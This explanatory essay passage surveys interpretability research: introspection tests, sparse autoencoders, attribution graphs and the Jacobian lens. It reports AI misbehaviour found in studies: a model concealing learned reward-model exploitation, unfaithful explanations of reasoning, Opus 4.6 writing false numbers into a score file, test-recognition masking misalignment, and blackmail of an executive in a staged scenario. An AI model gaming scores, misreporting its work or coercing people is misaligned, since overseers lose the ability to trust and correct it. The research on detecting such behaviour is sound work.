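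What the models are noticing is less clear. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) added trials that left the activations alone and instead stated in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some topic. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B, which had matched Claude's pattern on the original task, often reported these as injected thoughts too. When the models could also answer that the prompt had been manipulated, Llama did little better than chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. So the models may only be detecting that something is odd. Lindsey had checked that injections didn't make Claude say yes to unrelated questions. This rules out a general bias towards yes, but Claude could still have been detecting only that something was odd. Singh and colleagues couldn't run their version on the Claude models he tested.

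Naming an injected concept is harder than detecting it. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) also found no false alarms, in 30 control trials with a Qwen model and 50 with a Llama model. But the models often detected an injection and then named the wrong concept, and "apple" was a common guess. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' Qwen model did better than chance at picking which of nine concepts they had injected. Its answers carried 1.05 bits of information at best, about a third of the 3.17 bits that perfect answers would carry if each concept were equally common.

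Results from the second half of 2026 are also mixed. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) found that injections changed the models' reports, and concluded that models process information about their own state before they answer. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) injected a state associated with pain. The injected state changed the model's behaviour, and the model could be trained to name it without error. Without that training, the model's rate of reports exceeded the rate in matched control trials only once, by 2.2 percentage points.

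None of these experiments involved asking a model why it made a decision. The best models in Lindsey's study failed to notice an injected concept four times in five, and noticing one is a much simpler task than reporting that a postcode influenced a decision more than a debt did.

A model can contain traces of a state it fails to report. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B gave the same answer in every scorable trial when asked whether anything had changed. But its stated confidence was lower after an intervention, enough to pick the altered run out of a pair 65% of the time, and its activations contained the information missing from its answers. Activations can also show whether a model will use a planted hint. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) cites work by Mirtaheri and Belkin in which simple detectors, reading a model's activations before it had written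 any reasoning, predicted this as well as a language model that read the entire chain of thought.

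## What researchers can read from a model's internals

A detector trained to recognise a planted hint can find only what its makers chose to look for. Hugo wants to know why a model refused Greta's loan, but he can't list every possible reason in advance. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations, without knowing the reasons beforehand.

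### From activations to features

A language model turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a long list of numbers, called activations, and recalculates them layer by layer to predict the next token. Anyone who has the model's files can record all these numbers, but they are hard to interpret because most neurons respond to several unrelated things. According to *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), this is probably partly because models represent more concepts than they have neurons, which researchers call superposition.

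An invented model with two neurons can still represent three concepts if each has its own pattern.

| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | 1 | 0 |
| French | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Music | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A sentence about Texas and French gives activations of 0.5 and 0.87, and neither number alone reveals the two concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few patterns, called features. Its training minimises

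(reconstruction error)² + λ × (sum of the feature strengths)

The first term makes the sum match the activations. The second, weighted by λ, discourages the network from using more features than necessary. In the example, Texas at strength 1 plus French at strength 1 matches exactly. Texas at 3, French at 3 and music at 2 also matches, because equal amounts of all three patterns cancel out. The penalty is smaller for the first solution, because its strengths add up to 2 rather than 8.

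In a real model, nobody knows the patterns beforehand, so the autoencoder has to learn them from a huge number of recorded activations. People or other AI models then label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. If so, Anthropic had found about 3% of them at most.

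### Tracing an answer

A list of active features doesn't show which ones produced the answer. Lindsey and colleagues therefore used a transcoder, which is similar to an autoencoder but learns to imitate what part of a model does, not just describe its state. They replaced the neurons of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, with 30 million features. In this replacement model, they could calculate how much each feature contributed to later features and to the next token.

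The replacement only approximates the real model, so for each prompt the researchers add correction terms to make up the difference, and nobody can interpret those terms. The researchers also copy the real model's attention patterns, which determine what information moves from one word to another, without explaining how the model arrived at them.

The result is an attribution graph, a diagram whose points are features and whose arrows are their contributions. The researchers remove the weak contributions, then group related features by hand. When Haiku completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin".

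The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers test it by changing features in Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, Haiku named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, it answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that Haiku used the state as an intermediate step. The graph also had arrows running straight from Dallas to Austin, so this wasn't the only route.

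Other tests are less convincing. The way the researchers make their changes guarantees that some effects inside the model will match the graph, so they rely mostly on changes in the output. They also sometimes have to raise a feature far above its natural strength. To make Haiku give synonyms of "small" instead of antonyms, they set the synonym features to six times their strength in an ordinary prompt. If a feature changes the answer only at such a strength, the graph is probably missing other parts of the mechanism.

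### How the model adds 36 and 59

Haiku answers 95 when asked for the sum of 36 and 59. Lindsey and colleagues traced that answer to two calculations that run in parallel. The first estimates the sum roughly, with features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 leading to a feature for "the sum is near 92". The second finds the exact last digit, with features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 leading to one for a sum ending in 5. Together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

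They then asked Haiku how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to make 9. Schools teach this method, and the arithmetic is correct, but the graph showed a different calculation. The researchers also traced how Haiku produced the 95 in this conversation, and found the same features as before.

The researchers attribute the mismatch between how the model adds and how it says it adds to the way it learned each skill. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and it learned to add through adjustments that rewarded correct predictions. Neither process required the explanation to describe the method the model uses.

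The graph is incomplete, so it can't rule out carrying anywhere in the model, but the researchers confirmed the part about last digits in a very different setting. Haiku was completing a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, and predicted the year 1995. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 36 + 1959. When the researchers replaced the feature for "6 plus 9" with one for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed to 1998.

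A model's false account of how it added two numbers does no harm, because anyone can check the sum. In another case, Claude was given a target answer to a harder problem. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's plain-language summary, explains that Claude settled on the number the calculation should reach and then worked out steps that would lead there. Hint experiments can show that something other than the stated steps influenced an answer. The graph also showed how that influence worked, by tracing an intermediate value in the written steps back to the target.

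### One prompt in four

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The figure is their rough judgment, and they chose their published examples from the successes. They say that even in those examples, they captured only a small part of what the model was doing.

One unsatisfying graph came from a medical example. The researchers described a man with breathlessness, tiredness and swollen ankles, and told Haiku to choose one further symptom to ask about. Haiku chose chest pain and explained that it would help tell heart conditions apart. The graph contained features for heart failure and for acute coronary syndrome, and both favoured chest pain. But the researchers couldn't tell from the graph whether Haiku had compared how likely chest pain was in each condition, which is what would make it a good question.

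The method did better on a model with a hidden behaviour. Another team had trained the model to exploit known biases in reward models, the programs that score answers during training, and had penalised it for mentioning those biases. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature for the biases that was active in all 100 test conversations, but in only one of 100 when they gave the model the same requests without the conversation format. The model tended to add an unrequested rhyme after a poem, and suppressing the bias features cut the probability of the rhyme from about 48% to 12%.

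That is evidence of a motive the model had learned to conceal, but the researchers knew in advance what to look for, which made the search much easier. Amodei describes a harder exercise, in which one team planted a flaw in a model and several other teams had to find it. More than one succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools.

A motive that researchers identify correctly can still explain only a small part of a model's behavior. The same model recommended chocolate as a soup ingredient, which was another of the biases. The bias features contributed to this recommendation, but most of the influence came from features that are active in ordinary recipes, apparently because training had also given the model a simple tendency to mention chocolate whenever it discussed food.

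### Google DeepMind's change of direction

By the time Lindsey and colleagues published their graphs in March 2025, other researchers were losing confidence in the features the graphs were built from. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains the basic difficulty, which is that nobody has a list of a model's true features to compare the results with. An autoencoder can closely reproduce the model's activations using patterns that look meaningful and still divide those activations up in the wrong way.

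One answer is to test whether the features are useful. That same month, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported trying to detect harmful requests from the activations of Gemma 2 9B. They trained detectors on about 4,000 prompts, then tested them on new kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts written to get round a model's safety training. They expected detectors built on autoencoder features to work well on the new prompts, because a detector that uses a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to learn accidental patterns.

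The competing method was a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight learned from labelled examples and adds up the results. The probe was almost perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. The best single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training prompts. A combination of about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on new jailbreaks. Training the autoencoder further on chats closed only about half the gap. A probe also did worse when the team gave it the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activations, which suggests the autoencoder had lost relevant information.

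The features did help the team notice that its harmful and harmless prompts differed in irrelevant ways, such as ending in brackets. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, got similar results with simple methods, both for detection and finding faults in data. Smith and colleagues decided to give autoencoder research a lower priority. They still considered autoencoders useful for exploring a model's unexpected behaviour, and thought no single negative result was decisive. They were more worried that so few people had found a task on which autoencoders clearly beat simpler methods.

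Their experiment is a fair test of detection, which is a different task from explanation. A probe can show that a model represents harmful intent, but not that this caused the refusal. Similarly, a probe might read Greta's postcode from the activations even if the postcode had no effect on the decision. Somebody also has to decide what a probe should look for, which is the problem autoencoders were supposed to solve.

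In December 2025 the DeepMind team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks and would work on narrower problems where it could measure success. Nanda (2025), who leads the team and helped found the field, presented the change in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

The team cited technical reasons as well as disappointing results. The reconstruction error of autoencoders showed no sign of disappearing. When researchers disable a component, the model can also compensate, which makes an important component look unimportant. The behaviour that matters most now involves long chains of thought and the use of outside tools, which are far more complicated than a one-word answer about Texas.

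Its leading example of the new approach came from Anthropic. Tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had found no misaligned behaviour, but the model was good at recognising tests. When Lindsey's team subtracted a pattern associated with that recognition from the activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They had derived the pattern from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and autoencoder features worked no better. The result was useful even though nobody fully understood the model. But changing activations can have side effects, so some of the 8% might have come from those rather than from the model failing to recognise the test.

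DeepMind's team called full reverse-engineering "one bet among several" and thought an additional researcher would achieve more elsewhere, though it didn't say the goal was impossible.

### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They had looked for a particular kind of internal pattern: one that makes the model more likely to say a given word, either immediately or later on. Their method, the Jacobian lens, doesn't need an autoencoder. For each layer, they measured how a small change in the activations *h* alters the model's final internal state, and averaged the result over 1,000 prompts and all later positions in the text:

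J = average of (change in final state ÷ change in h)

word scores = W × norm(J × h)

Here "norm" rescales the numbers, and W is the matrix the model uses to convert its final state into a score for every token. The highest-scoring tokens form a short list of words the model is disposed to say.

Averaging across contexts separates a concept from its use in a single sentence. Suppose a pattern raises the score of "spider" by 1 in every context, and raises the score of "eight" by 3 but only in the one context in ten that asks about legs. The averages are 1 and 0.3, so "spider" ranks higher.

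Anthropic's summary of the research, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), gives a similar example. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, Claude answered 8, and "spider" appeared in the lens although neither the question nor the answer contained the word. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6. Replacing the pattern for "France" with the one for "China" changed its answers about the capital, language, continent and currency, so several calculations must have used the same pattern.

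Anthropic calls the collection of these patterns the J-space. At any moment it contains only a few dozen concepts, which make up under 10% of the model's internal activity. When the researchers deleted its contents, Claude still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its performance on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero. They also replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while Claude was reading a Spanish text. Claude then named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author who wrote in the text's language, but it still continued the text in Spanish when asked to.

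This helps explain the mixed results of the introspection experiments. Claude could report the contents of its J-space when asked, including concepts the researchers had injected, but was less able to report patterns outside it. If that holds generally, a model may be able to accurately describe its deliberate reasoning while having little access to the rest of its processing.

Researchers have also used the lens to detect misbehaviour. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic asked it to improve a system's performance score, and the model instead typed false numbers into the score file. As it did so, the lens showed the word "manipulation". In a staged scenario that tempted Sonnet 4.5 to blackmail an executive, the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything. When researchers turned off the internal patterns behind those words, the model sometimes did resort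 to blackmail.

The lens produces a list of words but doesn't show how they are related. If "debt", "postcode" and "refuse" all appeared while a model was reading Greta's file, Hugo couldn't tell whether the postcode had influenced the refusal or had merely been represented in the model. To find out, researchers would have to alter each pattern and see whether the decision changed, as they did with the spider. They also have to guess what some words mean. "Realistic" appeared as Opus 4.6 decided to edit the file, and Anthropic thinks this likely reflects an intention to make the false data look plausible.

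Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the lens captures the J-space only approximately. In its basic form, it finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readings from roughly the first third of the model's layers are mostly noise. A larger gap is the nine-tenths of activity that lies outside the J-space. Since Claude can answer multiple-choice questions without the J-space, the lens might never show what influenced such an answer. Quick judgments about people could work the same way. A bias the model had absorbed as a habit, like the one towards chocolate, would then be hard for the model to report and for the lens to detect.

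Anthropic released the code for the method, and people outside the company have begun to try it. *J-Space*, an independent explanation on the website Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model. This is some evidence that the method works on models other than Claude, but outsiders can't repeat the experiments on Claude itself without access to its activations.

### Amodei's goal and other forecasts

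In an April 2025 essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. His forecast was more cautious than this goal, which people have quoted as a prediction. He would "bet strongly" that within five to ten years interpretability would be a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems even in very advanced AI. He feared this would be too late, because AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027.

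Neel Nanda replied in a personal capacity in *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*. He accepted that a deceptive AI would find it harder to fake its internal computations than its words. But he argued that people who distrust behavioural tests for being imperfect should apply the same standard to interpretability, where superposition and tool errors also prevent confident conclusions. He expected neither approach to provide highly reliable safeguards against superintelligence without a breakthrough, and recommended combining several imperfect methods. He first presented the post as a rebuttal of the claim that interpretability was the *only* reliable path, but corrected this because Amodei hadn't explicitly made that claim.

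Nanda and Amodei disagree less than the titles of their essays suggest. Nanda had in mind something like a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe caused by a system far more intelligent than people. Amodei's goal for 2027 was to detect "most" problems in the models of that time, which could mean little more than half, so both could turn out to be right. They disagree more clearly about Amodei's longer-term bet, though Nanda admits that he can't predict what large numbers of AI researchers might discover. In an interview later in 2025, Wiblin summarised Nanda as believing that the field's most ambitious vision was "probably dead".

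| Forecast or goal, made in 2025 | Date | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's goal: reliably detect most model problems | By 2027 | Not shown to be met |
| Amodei's bet: reliable diagnosis of very advanced AI | 2030–2035 | Open |
| Smith and colleagues: autoencoders unlikely to transform the field "any time soon" | None | Consistent with events so far |
| Nanda: no highly reliable safeguard for superintelligence without a breakthrough | None | Can't be tested yet |

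"By 2027" could mean before the year begins or before it ends, so Anthropic may have another year. The audit of Opus 4.6 shows that Anthropic's tools can detect some real problems. But it doesn't show what share of problems they detect, because nobody knows how many they missed.

In a fair test, one team could plant hidden faults in some of 100 models, and other teams would examine all 100 without knowing which were faulty. Including sound models matters because a tool can find most faults and still be unreliable. If five of the 100 had a fault, a tool that caught 90% of faults and wrongly flagged 10% of sound models would flag about 14 models on average, two-thirds of them wrongly.

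The forecast about autoencoders has held up so far, and the Jacobian lens gives it some support because it is a useful new tool that doesn't depend on autoencoders. But attribution graphs use features closely related to those from autoencoders, and researchers have since extended the graphs to cover some of what attention does. The ESPAI questions about explanations in 2028 and 2043 can't be used as a forecast of interpretability, because a model could meet the conditions in either question without anyone reading its internals.

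### From one traced answer to any answer

Users of a commercial product can't trace why Haiku wrote "Austin" the way a specialist can, because they don't have the model's activations. They would also need a trained replacement model and some practice. Lindsey and colleagues warn that even their interface for exploring graphs takes time to learn.

Each graph also explains only one token. That is enough for "Austin" or "95", but a reasoning model might write 2,000 tokens before it recommends refusing a loan. Most of those tokens won't matter, and researchers have to work out which ones do. Suppose the decision depended on three tokens and researchers had a one-in-four chance of understanding each. If the chances were independent, they would understand all three only 1.6% of the time. The true figure could be higher, because a prompt that yields one good graph may yield others. It could also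 be lower, because the one-in-four rate comes from a small model and fairly simple prompts.

Once researchers have calculated J for each layer, the Jacobian lens can give a reading at every token with little extra computing. It could therefore cover far more answers than hand-made graphs, but it would explain each one in much less detail.

Automation could also reduce the work of making graphs, and Amodei wrote that Anthropic was working on it. A company might one day offer a button that traces a decision and describes the result in plain language. Hugo would then have another explanation that he couldn't check. He would be relying on the labels someone gave the features, the choice of which contributions to leave out, and the final summary. The company could give him good reason to trust the tool by publishing how often it identified causes that independent testers had planted.

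For some questions, editing Greta's file and rerunning the model is still simpler. This doesn't show how the model uses a fact, but Hugo may not need to know that. However, a file may contain hundreds of facts, and he has to think of the right ones to change. Interpretability could help him choose. If a reading of the model's internals showed "neighbourhood" while it was processing her application, Hugo would know to try a different postcode.
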